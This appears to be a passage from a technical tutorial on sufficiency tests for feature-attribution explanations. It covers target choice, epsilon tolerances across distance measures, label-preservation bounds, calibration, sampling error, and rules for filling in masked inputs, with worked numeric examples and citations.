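The original output is also a weak target when the model's output barely changes with the whole input hidden. Bharti, Yi and Sulam tested a model that detects bleeding in brain scans, and its output on an average image was about 0.64. If the model's output on a scan were 0.70, replacing the whole scan with the average image would change the output by only 0.06, so the empty subset would count as sufficient at ε = 0.10. With full confidence as the target, the empty subset would not be sufficient, at a distance of 0.36, but neither would the full scan, at 0.30.

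Carton and colleagues found a real case of this problem in a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment, and for one harmless comment an empty rationale had a sufficiency score of 0.971 out of 1. They rescaled the score so that an empty rationale gets 0 and one that loses no probability gets 1. After rescaling, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than an empty one. Candidate A scores 0.95 on this scale.

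### The case for the confident target

Using full confidence as the target isolates the evidence for one class. B passes because it contains two words that support "positive" and leaves out the criticism. If someone asks what in the review supports that label, "acting" and "superb" is a better answer than "superb" alone, even though the model is more confident on those two words than on the full review.

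Full confidence is also a simpler target to use, because it needs only one probability. With the original output as the target, total variation distance requires every class's probability on both inputs. This difference matters most for language models, which have many possible next tokens. Tests of how much context a language model needs can still use either target.

The drawback of the confident target is that it rewards leaving out evidence against the prediction. B can therefore accurately show the evidence for the prediction without showing how close the decision was. Anyone who reads B as an account of the whole prediction will overestimate the model's confidence.

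Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between criteria should depend on what the explanation claims. A loan refusal notice, for example, makes a claim about one outcome and does not need to list points in the applicant's favour, so full confidence is the better target. Passing that test is not enough, however, because the notice must include every principal reason for the refusal, and a sufficient subset can omit some of them. For a doctor comparing two likely diagnoses, the model's original output is the better target.

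### Keeping only the top label

Checking only the top label is a much weaker test, which even the empty candidate passes in the film review. Kelly and Chockler accept this in their basic definition, where the explanation is the empty set if a fully masked image keeps its label. They add an optional minimum confidence because explanations can be poor when confidence is much lower. In one of their examples, a few pixels preserve the label "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image.

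When a model outputs only a label, with no probabilities, the two targets are the same, because the original output already puts all the probability on one class. A researcher can still get a graded score by filling in the hidden features many times and counting how often the label stays the same. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines sufficiency as the probability that it does. If 90% of the completed inputs keep the label, the score is 0.90, and the total variation distance between the average output and the target is 0.10.

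The paper also averages this score over all inputs and proves that the average never falls when the candidate gains a feature. But revealing more of a single masked input can change its label. Kelly and Chockler found a small subset of a ladybug picture that was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 pixels from the same picture changed the label to a young newt.

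## What does an epsilon threshold guarantee?

With full confidence as the target, a tolerance ε amounts to a minimum probability for the target class. The total variation distance is $1-p$, so a candidate passes when

$$p \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

If the distance is $-\ln p$ instead, the condition $-\ln p \le \varepsilon$ becomes

$$p \ge e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

For Hellinger distance, the condition is $p \ge (1-\varepsilon^2)^2$. Jensen–Shannon divergence has no such simple formula, but the minimum $p$ can be found numerically. The table gives the lowest probability that passes.

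| ε | Total variation | $-\ln p$ | Hellinger | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.863 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.922 | 0.529 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.122 |

Readers can interpret a value of ε only if they know which distance it applies to. At ε = 0.10, for example, candidate A in the film review ($p$ = 0.78) passes under Jensen–Shannon divergence and fails under the other three.

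When the target is the original output, a total variation tolerance of ε means that no class or group of classes can gain or lose more than ε in probability. This is because the distance equals the total probability that some classes gain, which is also the total that the others lose. For the scan with probabilities of 0.55 for a tumour, 0.40 for a cyst and 0.05 for healthy tissue, the probability of a tumour or a cyst is 0.95. If part of the scan passes with ε = 0.10, that probability is still at least 0.85 when the model sees only that part.

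### When the label must survive

If $p$ is above ½, the target class must be the most probable one, because the other classes share less than ½ between them. When the target distribution puts all its probability on one class, the predicted label therefore stays the same whenever total variation is below ½ or $-\ln p$ is below ln 2, about 0.693. The equivalent thresholds are 0.541 for Hellinger distance and 0.216 for Jensen–Shannon divergence.

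A larger distance does not prove that the label changed. With $K$ classes, the target class can remain the most probable with a probability barely above $1/K$. The label is certain to change only when $p$ falls below $1/K$, since some other class must then be above it. For the film review's three classes, that means a total variation distance of more than 0.667. The fully hidden review has a distance of 0.60, which does not determine whether the label changes. In this case, it stays "positive".

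With the original output as the target, the limit depends on how close the decision was. Let $m$ be the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes on the full input, and let $d$ be the total variation distance. The top class can lose at most $d$, and any rival can gain at most $d$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2d$. The label survives if

$$d < \frac{m}{2}.$$

The full film review has a gap of 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, so any distance below 0.325 guarantees the same predicted label. The scan has a gap of only 0.15, so its limit is 0.075. A tolerance of 0.10 is too loose to guarantee the scan's label, because a candidate with the output (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) passes even though the model now predicts a cyst. The rule for the confident target is the special case where the gap is 1.

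Some tests compare only the target class's probability with its original value, $p_0$. These tests need a smaller tolerance to guarantee that the label stays the same, because they don't limit how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The guarantee holds only if ε is below $p_0 - ½$, which is 0.05 for the scan.

### Guarantees from KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence with total variation distance. For any two distributions,

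$$KL \ge 2\,TV^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad TV \le \sqrt{KL/2}.$$

If the KL divergence is 0.10, total variation is at most 0.224. A small total variation does not, in general, limit KL divergence, which can still be infinite.

By Pinsker's inequality and the half-gap rule, the label stays the same if the KL divergence from the original output to the masked one is below $m^2/2$. Mirzanejad (2026) proves this in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* for language models that save memory by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. For the film review, the limit is 0.211. Candidates A, B and C have divergences of 0.019, 0.090 and 0.060, so all three are guaranteed to keep the label. The fully hidden review, at 0.347, has no such guarantee. The limit is slightly stricter than necessary, because "positive" remains the most likely label at any divergence below 0.244, the value when it and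 "neutral" split their combined 0.95 equally.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use the same inequality to work out what a change in the wording of a model's answer implies about the probabilities behind it. They study language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and they test a document's influence by removing it and letting the model answer again. Their software did not report token probabilities, so they compared the wording of the two answers.

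Their bound uses ε for the model's uncertainty about its top token. Suppose that with all the documents present, the model gives its top token a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, with ε below ½, and always outputs the most probable token. If the answer changes, then at the first token that differs,

$$KL \ge 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon\right)^2.$$

The proof takes three steps:

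1. With all the documents, the original token has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.
2. After the removal, another token is at least as probable, so the original token has at most ½. Its probability has fallen by at least $½-\varepsilon$, and the total variation distance is at least that large.
3. Pinsker's inequality turns this distance into the bound on KL divergence.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a changed answer implies a divergence of at least 0.405. The bound also follows from Mirzanejad's result. If the top token has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the runner-up has at most $\varepsilon$, so the gap between them is at least $1-2\varepsilon$. Half the square of $1-2\varepsilon$ is $2(\tfrac{1}{2}-\varepsilon)^2$.

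The published bound is weaker than it needs to be because it uses Pinsker's inequality. Grouping all the other tokens together and computing the divergence directly raises the minimum from 0.405 to 0.495. As ε approaches 0, this sharper minimum approaches ln 2, the same limit as for the confident target, while the published bound approaches 0.5.

Faizan and Alharthi stress that an unchanged answer proves much less. If the probabilities of the top two tokens go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the answer stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.226 (the paper misprints it as 0.092). Their experiment removes one document, which tests necessity, but the inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to a sufficiency test that keeps one document and hides the rest.

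### Tolerances that are too strict or too loose

An ε can guarantee that the label stays the same and still be useless. When the target is full confidence in the predicted label, the total variation distance is 0.20 for the full film review and 0.60 for the fully hidden review. If ε is below 0.20, the full review fails, so the whole input counts as insufficient for the prediction the model made from it. If ε is 0.60 or more, the empty subset passes. Only values from 0.20 up to but not including 0.60 avoid both problems.

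Running the model twice more, once on the full input and once on the fully masked input, is enough to find this range. In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues explain a prediction only if the full input reaches the threshold, and they return nothing if the fully masked input also reaches it.

The full-input check can exclude many predictions, so average results from such tests describe only the model's confident ones. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) required a probability of at least 0.99 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Of 10,000 test images, between 7,829 and 9,048 qualified, depending on the classifier. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set with a thousand classes, they lowered the requirement to 0.90, and 23,080 validation images qualified, fewer than half.

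The check can also exclude inputs that contain a passing subset. For example, Candidate B passes at ε = 0.10 although the full review fails. This may be common, since the overinterpretation study found that its CIFAR-10 classifiers were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident on the best 5% of pixels than on full images. Excluding these inputs makes sense if the aim is to explain a confident prediction, because the model's prediction on the full input was not confident.

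The useful range of ε can be narrow. The brain-scan model in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* outputs about 0.64 on an average image, so any ε from 0.36 up to ½ guarantees the label "bleeding" but also accepts the empty subset as an explanation. If the model gave a full scan a probability below 0.64, any ε that accepted the scan would also accept the empty subset.

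With the original output as the target, the full input always passes, so epsilon needs only an upper limit. The simplest limit is the distance between the original output and the output with everything hidden. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* uses half that distance as a condition for some of its proofs. If epsilon is below half the distance, a passing candidate's output must be closer to the original output than to the output with everything hidden. For the film review, the two limits are 0.40 and 0.20 in total variation distance.

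### Adding parts can break sufficiency

Adding words to a part of an input that is sufficient for a prediction can make it insufficient. In the film review example, candidate B contains A, C contains B, and the full review contains all three. With ε = 0.10 and the confident target, B and C pass, but the full review fails because it includes words such as "drags". With the original output as the target, A passes, B and C fail, and the full review passes. In this second case, adding "acting" to "superb" removes sufficiency even though it adds no evidence against the prediction.

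Carter and colleagues masked more and more pixels of a handwritten 9, using a threshold of 0.7. The classifier's probability for "9" fell below the threshold, then rose above it again. A search that stopped at the first failure would have returned a subset with a probability of 0.700, but by continuing they found a much smaller one with a probability of 0.704. Adding pixels can also change the predicted label, as when a few added pixels changed it from ladybug to newt.

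*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* therefore defines a stronger property. A subset is ε-*super-sufficient* if it and every subset that contains it are ε-sufficient. Candidate A passes at ε = 0.10 with the original output as the target, but it is not super-sufficient, because B contains A and fails.

If part of an input is super-sufficient, revealing more of the input cannot overturn the result. Checking this can take many tests. The review has ten words, so 512 subsets contain "superb", and each additional word doubles that number. When the target is full confidence, a single test of the full input can rule out super-sufficiency. If the full input fails, no subset is super-sufficient, because the full input contains them all.

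### Temperature changes the result without changing the label

Many programs divide the model's scores by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. Lower temperatures make the output more confident. For scores of (2, 0, 0), the probability of the first class is 0.58 at temperature 2, 0.79 at temperature 1 and 0.96 at temperature 0.5. Dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so the label never changes. But with ε = 0.10 and a confident target, the candidate passes only at the lowest of these temperatures.

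With three or more classes, temperature can change which candidate ranks first. At temperature 1, a candidate with scores of (1, 0, −10) gives the target class, listed first, a probability of 0.73, and one with scores of (1.2, 0, 0) gives it 0.62. At temperature 0.2, the second candidate is slightly ahead, with 0.995 against 0.993. This happens because the probability at low temperatures depends mostly on the target's lead over the next-highest class, and raising the temperature gives more weight to how many other classes have scores near the target's.

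People usually adjust the temperature for *calibration*, which aims to make confidence match accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues calibrated one classifier of each type by fitting a single temperature on 5,000 images. They then repeated their search for sufficient subsets, still requiring a probability of 0.99.

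| Classifier | Images that qualify, before | After | Average subset size, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7,829 | 5,805 | 2.36% of pixels | 2.94% |
| ResNet18 | 8,596 | 5,934 | 2.53% | 3.54% |
| VGG16 | 9,048 | 23 | 2.18% | 8.26% |

After calibration, VGG16 gave the same labels, but almost none of its predictions still met the threshold. Its average subset size rose, but the rise is hard to interpret because the average after calibration covers only 23 images. The researchers still considered the subsets far too small for people to recognise what the images showed, so calibration did not remove the effect they were studying. The results did show that a confidence of 99% can mean very different things for models with similar accuracy.

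Calibration on full inputs does not guarantee calibration on masked ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that a single temperature can work unevenly across levels of confidence and fail when the kind of input changes. Hiding most of an image is a large change of this kind.

*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) proposes fitting ten temperatures, each for a different range of masking. This gives the probabilities a clearer meaning without changing any predicted label. However, two candidates with identical scores can then get different probabilities, and so different results, if their sizes fall into different ranges. Whichever method a researcher uses, the temperature belongs next to ε in the test report.

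### Sampling error

Some fill-in rules replace the hidden parts with random values, so the test has to estimate the model's average output from a limited number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed. For $n$ independent samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as $p$, the chance that their average is wrong by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

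$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2t^2}.$$

An error below 0.05 requires 738 samples, and an error below 0.01 requires about 18,400. The formula applies to any model and any distribution of fill-ins, so it often overestimates the number of samples needed. Fewer may be enough if the outputs vary little.

Suppose ε is 0.10, so the average $p$ must be at least 0.90, and 738 samples give an average of 0.93. The true average could be as low as 0.88, so the result is undecided. A sample average of 0.96 would clearly pass, and 0.84 would clearly fail.

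Testing many candidates makes a false pass more likely. To keep the error below 0.05 for all of 1,000 candidates at once, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 2,120 samples per candidate. That is less than three times the number needed for one candidate, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This calculation assumes that the researcher lists the candidates before drawing the samples. If the search uses earlier results to choose later candidates, the researcher should check the selected candidate on fresh samples.

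Even when the average $p$ is known exactly, individual fill-ins can differ from it. If the average is at least $1-\varepsilon$, the average shortfall from 1 is at most ε. Fill-ins that reduce $p$ to ½ or less each have a shortfall of at least ½, so they can make up at most 2ε of the total. With ε = 0.10, the label is therefore guaranteed to stay the same in at least 80% of fill-ins, but it may change in the others.

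### Absolute and relative thresholds

So far the required probability has been the same for every input. A *relative* threshold instead requires a fraction δ (delta) of the original confidence $p_0$:

$$p \ge \delta p_0.$$

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) sets this fraction, δ, to 90% when searching for small regions that explain an image classifier's output, and *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* uses the same rule. Kelly and Chockler let the user choose δ and also require the label to stay the same. If the distance is total variation from the confident target, the rule is equivalent to a tolerance of $1-\delta p_0$, which is larger when the original prediction is less certain.

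| Original confidence | Required by an absolute threshold of 0.90 | Required by a relative threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.891 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |

The full input always meets a relative threshold, so researchers can test uncertain predictions as well as confident ones. But the guarantee is weaker. In the last two rows, the required probability is below ½, so another class could be more probable than the target. Kelly and Chockler prevent this by checking the label separately.

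Whether a subset counts as sufficient depends on δ, the fraction of the full input's confidence that it must keep. In one example, a classifier mistook a picture of street objects for an ox. Its confidence was 0.29 on the full picture and 0.18 on the subset identified as sufficient, about 62% as much. That subset passes if δ is 0.6 but not if it is 0.9.

A relative threshold does not solve the problem of the empty subset. For a brain scan with an output of 0.70, 90% of the original confidence is 0.63, and the average image alone scores about 0.64. A better rule would require a fraction of the *increase* over the fully hidden input:

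$$p \ge p_{\varnothing} + \delta\,(p_0 - p_{\varnothing}),$$

where $p_{\varnothing}$ is the probability with everything hidden. This is a threshold on the rescaled score that Carton and colleagues use. When $p_0$ is larger than $p_{\varnothing}$ and δ is above 0 and at most 1, the full input always passes and the empty subset always fails. For the film review with δ = 0.9, the required probability is 0.76, so A, B and C pass.

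The rule becomes fragile when the increase is small. For the scan, it requires a probability of 0.694, only 0.006 below the original. With random fill-ins, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of more than 51,000 for measuring such a small difference. It may then be more informative to report that the scan barely changed the model's prediction.

### The same letters for different quantities

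Papers on sufficient subsets use ε and δ for different quantities, so a small value can be strict in one paper and lenient in another.

An *output tolerance* is the most the output can change while part of the input still counts as sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* calls it ε. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls it δ and uses ε for the *radius* within which the features outside the explanation may change. Its definition requires the output to stay within δ of its original value for every change inside that radius, and a solver proves that it does.

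A small radius hides very little of the input. If each pixel outside the explanation can change its brightness by only 1%, the model still receives almost the whole picture. With a radius of zero, even the empty subset passes. When a small subset passes with a small radius, this shows that the prediction is stable under slight changes to the rest of the input, not that the subset is enough alone.

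A third quantity, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls δ, is the required probability that the label stays the same when the hidden features take random values. If δ is 0.95, the label must stay the same in at least 95% of cases, and if δ is 1, in all of them.

| Source | ε | δ | Stricter when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* | Output tolerance | | ε is smaller |
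| Wu and colleagues | Radius of input changes | Output tolerance | ε is larger or δ is smaller |
| *Unifying Formal Explanations* | | Probability that the label survives | δ is larger |
| Kelly and Chockler | | Fraction of original confidence | δ is larger |

For Wu and colleagues, a δ of 0.05 is a strict tolerance on the output, but in *Unifying Formal Explanations* it allows the label to change up to 95% of the time. Faizan and Alharthi's ε instead describes the model's uncertainty before any of the input is hidden.

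Converting one quantity into another requires extra information. An average $p$ of at least 0.90 guarantees that the label survives in at least 80% of fill-ins, as shown above. But a label that survives in every fill-in could have a probability only slightly above $1/K$, which is 0.001 with a thousand classes.

### Choosing a value

ε has no standard value. In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues required an output of at least 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.85 for the aroma ratings of beer reviews. For 422 models that predict whether a protein binds to a piece of DNA, they set each threshold at the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so they explained only the top tenth. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) requires only that the label stay the same, so it needs no ε.

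The strongest reason to choose a particular ε is that a decision depends on it, which gives the threshold a meaning outside the explanation method. If a hospital refers patients whose scans score at least 0.90, then an ε of 0.10, measured from full confidence, tests whether part of the scan would have led to a referral on its own. Carter and colleagues similarly suggest choosing the threshold from the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

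Without such a decision, the half-gap rule gives an upper limit for tests that use total variation distance from the original output, and the distance to the output on the fully hidden input gives another. Sampling error sets a practical lower limit, since it makes little sense to require agreement within 0.01 when the estimates can be wrong by 0.05. A researcher could also measure how much the output changes under edits that should not matter, such as correcting a typo in a review, and avoid setting ε below that amount.

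These considerations usually leave a range of reasonable values for ε. Lowering ε can never make the smallest passing subset smaller, because any subset that passes a strict test also passes a looser one. The overinterpretation study plots average subset size against the threshold, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on one choice of ε. For a single candidate subset, reporting the distance is enough, because it is the smallest ε at which the subset passes.

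## What should replace the hidden part of the input?

Whatever replaces the hidden part of an input can itself affect the prediction. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Setting hidden pixels to zero makes them black, which adds evidence for "black cat". A candidate that contains only the cat's eyes might therefore pass a sufficiency test because of the black pixels around them.

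What a pass means depends on the fill-in rule.

| Fill-in rule | What a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Constant pixels | The candidate is enough on a plain background of that colour |
| Blurred pixels | The candidate is enough together with the rough shapes and colours of the rest |
| Mask token | The candidate is enough when markers stand in for the other words |
| Deletion | The candidate is enough as a short text of its own |
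| Samples from the data, given what is kept | The candidate is enough on average across realistic inputs that contain it |
| Worst-case values | The candidate is enough whatever the rest of the input contains |

### Constants and blurring

The simplest rule is to set every hidden feature to a constant, such as zero, mid-gray or the average value. This needs only one run of the model, but no constant is neutral for every model. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead uses noise, and computes it separately for each image to keep the masked image as close as possible to ordinary images.

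Blurring removes fine detail but leaves broad shapes. Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the hidden pixels, because the blurred image still depends on them, and they point out that large, smooth objects such as mountains remain. This can make a sufficiency test too easy to pass, because a blurred mountain outside the candidate may be enough by itself for the model to predict the label.

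### Mask tokens and deletion

Some language models, such as BERT, are first trained to predict the words behind mask tokens, so text containing these tokens at least partly resembles their training data. Researchers still use this rule. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* keeps the most important tokens and replaces all the others with the model's own mask token. Another option is deletion, which shortens the text. For candidate B in the film review, it leaves "acting superb", which is ungrammatical and lacks its original context. A third option, the *attention mask*, leaves the hidden tokens in place but stops the rest of the network from using them.

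The "soft" version of sufficiency, as *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) defines it, keeps each number in a word's internal representation with a probability equal to the word's importance score, so a word with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its numbers. This is meant to avoid the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. However, every word with a score above zero remains partly visible, so a good result does not show that any particular subset of words is enough for the prediction.

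### Samples from the data

The most realistic version of random fill-in draws the hidden values from the data, given what the candidate contains, and averages the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

One option is to draw the hidden values from their distribution conditional on the candidate part. If the candidate is the entry "pregnant" in a medical record, every draw for the patient's sex will be female. Copying the hidden values from another record chosen at random takes less computation, but it could combine "pregnant" with "male". Drawing each hidden feature from a different record also breaks the links among the hidden features. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional sampling is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

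Realistic draws can still make a feature look sufficient when the model ignores it. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and income is closely tied to postcode. If only the postcode is kept, most draws will have an income close to the applicant's, so the postcode will pass the test. It would fail if the incomes came from random applicants. Sampling conditional on the kept features therefore measures what they reveal about the prediction, even if the model doesn't use them. Because the draws depend on the population of inputs, a subset can also be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another.

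### Worst-case values

The strictest rule requires the distance to be at most ε for every possible way of filling in the hidden part. The sufficient reasons of Shih, Choi and Darwiche give the same kind of guarantee, but only require the predicted label to stay the same. The rule needs no assumptions about which inputs are likely, but a candidate can fail because of a single combination of values that never occurs in practice.

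Guaranteeing the label for all values of the hidden features usually requires a larger subset than making the label likely. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) measured the difference on Adult, a census dataset, using 11 features. Subsets that guaranteed the label contained 4.3 features on average. When the hidden features took realistic random values, two features were enough to preserve the label with an average probability of 0.95. The rule for filling in hidden features also affects how small a subset a model learns to select when researchers train it to explain itself.

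### Averaging the outputs or the distances

With random fill-ins, a researcher can average the outputs and then measure the distance, or measure the distance for each output and then average the distances. Suppose "superb" has two equally likely fill-ins, which give the outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.58, 0.23, 0.19). Their average is (0.78, 0.12, 0.10), the same as candidate A's output in the earlier examples.

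| Distance | Average the outputs first | Average the distances |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation from the confident target | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $-\ln p$ | 0.248 | 0.282 |
| Total variation from the original output | 0.05 | 0.20 |

To see why only the first row agrees, let $p_j$ be the probability of the target class with fill-in $j$, and let $w_j$ be the probability of that fill-in. The $w_j$ add up to 1, so for total variation from the confident target,

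$$\sum_j w_j(1-p_j) = 1-\sum_j w_j p_j.$$

The left side is the average distance and the right side is the distance of the average output, so the order never matters.

The graph of $-\ln p$ is curved. A straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve, which gives Jensen's inequality:

$$\sum_j w_j(-\ln p_j) \;\ge\; -\ln\Big(\sum_j w_j p_j\Big).$$

The two sides are equal only if every fill-in gives the same $p$. With ε = 0.25, candidate A passes if we average the outputs first and fails if we average the distances.

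For total variation from the original output, let $c_{ij}$ be the probability of class $i$ with fill-in $j$, and $o_i$ its original probability. Then for each class,

$$\Big|\sum_j w_j(c_{ij}-o_i)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,|c_{ij}-o_i|.$$

On the left, increases and decreases can cancel, as they do here for "positive", whose probability rises to 0.98 with one fill-in and falls to 0.58 with the other. With the confident target, they cannot cancel, because no output can give the target class a probability above 1 or another class a probability below 0.

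The framework of Covert and colleagues removes features first, so it applies any loss to the averaged output. This order is suited to finding what the model would predict, on average, from the candidate alone. Averaging the distances instead is better for checking whether individual completed inputs behave like the original. Both methods give the same result when there is only one masked input, as when a constant or a mask token replaces the hidden part. Shanklin and colleagues write the standard sufficiency score as an average in which a single masked input has all the weight.

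### Expected prediction or the same decision?

Another choice is whether to average the model's probabilities or its labels. Wang and colleagues compare two measures for a classifier that answers "positive" when its output $f$ is at least a threshold $T$. Both draw the hidden features from the data given the candidate, and both assume here that the original answer was "positive":

- The *expected prediction*, EP, is the average of $f$ over the fill-ins.
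- The *same-decision probability*, SDP, is the probability that $f$ is still at least $T$.

Wang and colleagues chose the expected prediction partly because the same-decision probability (SDP) ignores confidence. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a candidate that gives an output of 0.51 with every fill-in has an SDP of 1. A candidate that gives 0.99 in 95% of cases and 0.30 in the rest has a lower SDP, 0.95, but a higher expected prediction, 0.96 compared with 0.51. Wang and colleagues note that doctors care about the probability that a patient has cancer, not only about a yes-or-no answer.

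The other reason is that calculating SDP exactly is NP-hard, even when both the classifier and the model of the data are naive Bayes. Efficient methods can calculate expected predictions for several useful combinations of classifier and data model, including decision trees with a *probabilistic circuit*, a model of the data designed to make such averages tractable.

A high expected prediction also guarantees a minimum SDP. Let $U$ be the highest output that any fill-in can produce. Fill-ins that keep the decision contribute at most $U$ each to the average, and the others contribute less than $T$, so

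$$EP \le U \cdot SDP + T\,(1-SDP), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad SDP \ge \frac{EP-T}{U-T}.$$

With $T$ = 0.5, $U$ = 1 and an expected prediction (EP) of 0.90, SDP is at least 0.80, the same limit as in the earlier argument about individual fill-ins. The total variation distance from the confident target is exactly $1-EP$, so testing sufficiency with this distance is equivalent to testing it with the expected prediction.

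Wang and colleagues compared their subsets with those of Anchors, an earlier method that looks for features that almost always preserve the label when the others change. Anchors tests candidates on artificial variations of the input rather than on samples from a model of the data. For 50 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the researchers set Anchors' target probability to 0.95, but its subsets had an average SDP of only 0.66 with realistic fill-ins. Their own subsets reached 0.86 at the same size and 0.99 with ten pixels. The comparison favours their method, because the probabilistic circuit that guided its search also supplied the fill-ins for the test. On the census records, Anchors did just as well, scoring 0.98 to their method's 0.97.

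### The out-of-distribution objection

Masked inputs, such as a photograph that is 95% gray or a review reduced to one adjective among mask tokens, are often unlike anything in a model's training data. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*. The main objection to sufficiency tests is that the distance may measure the effect of the unfamiliar input rather than the evidence in the candidate. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same concern for text. The model may fail to use good evidence, which makes the candidate look less sufficient than it is, or happen to favour the target class, which makes it look more sufficient.

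The best-known form of the argument as applied to text comes from Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but training does little to determine how the model responds to strange inputs. The response therefore depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that initialised the model. Earlier critics had objected that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the lost information or from the strange input. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, the cause is clearly the replacement of the features.

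One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Every explanation of this model compares its output for a word with its output for the mask token, although the model had no data from which to learn what the mask token's output should be.

Hase and colleagues then tested how much different fill-in rules disturb a model. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and another ten of each on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. They hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. Every rule hid the same tokens, so they attributed any differences to the rule.

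Mask tokens and attention masks lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, replacing BERT's word representations with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using mask tokens. Deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the attention mask. Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging the outputs was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because these inputs look the most like real text. One possible reason is that a plausible but wrong word, such as "dull", can mislead a classifier in a way that a mask token cannot. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange an input is to a model.

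### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues' solution, *Counterfactual Training*, makes masked inputs part of the training data. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also reduced the drop in accuracy from masking by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between fill-in rules.

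Training on masked inputs also changed the sufficiency scores. On SNLI, the best subsets from a random search had an average score of −0.015 with ordinary models, so they preserved all of the original confidence. With models trained on masked inputs, the average was 0.154. On the other four datasets in the main results, the scores changed by less than 0.05. Hase and colleagues conclude that subsets that push confidence towards 1 are easier to find when the inputs are unlike those the model was trained on.

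According to Covert and colleagues, training a model with hidden features set to zero and a cross-entropy loss makes its output approximate the probability of the label given only the visible features. The zeros then signal that features are missing. However, ordinary training would have produced a different model, so Counterfactual Training suits a developer willing to deploy the new model but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

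*F-Fidelity*, from Zheng and colleagues, leaves the deployed model unchanged and fine-tunes a copy on randomly masked inputs. The masks do not depend on any explanation, so one copy can evaluate many explanation methods. To test an explanation, F-Fidelity hides a random selection of the parts outside it, and never more of the input than was masked during fine-tuning.

To check whether the scores were right, Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known order of quality. They took a good explanation method and replaced increasing shares of its output with noise, in most experiments from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. A reliable test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well the test's ranking matches the correct order when the test keeps the important parts, measured by rank correlation (1 is a perfect match).

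| Data | Ordinary test | Remove and retrain | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor readings | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

For images, the ordinary sufficiency-type test ranked the versions perfectly, despite the strange inputs. F-Fidelity's advantage there was in the opposite test, which removes the important parts. In one such comparison, the ordinary test ranked the explanations in nearly the reverse of the correct order, while F-Fidelity ranked them mostly correctly. The out-of-distribution problem may therefore affect tests of necessity more than tests of sufficiency, at least when ranking methods that differ a lot.

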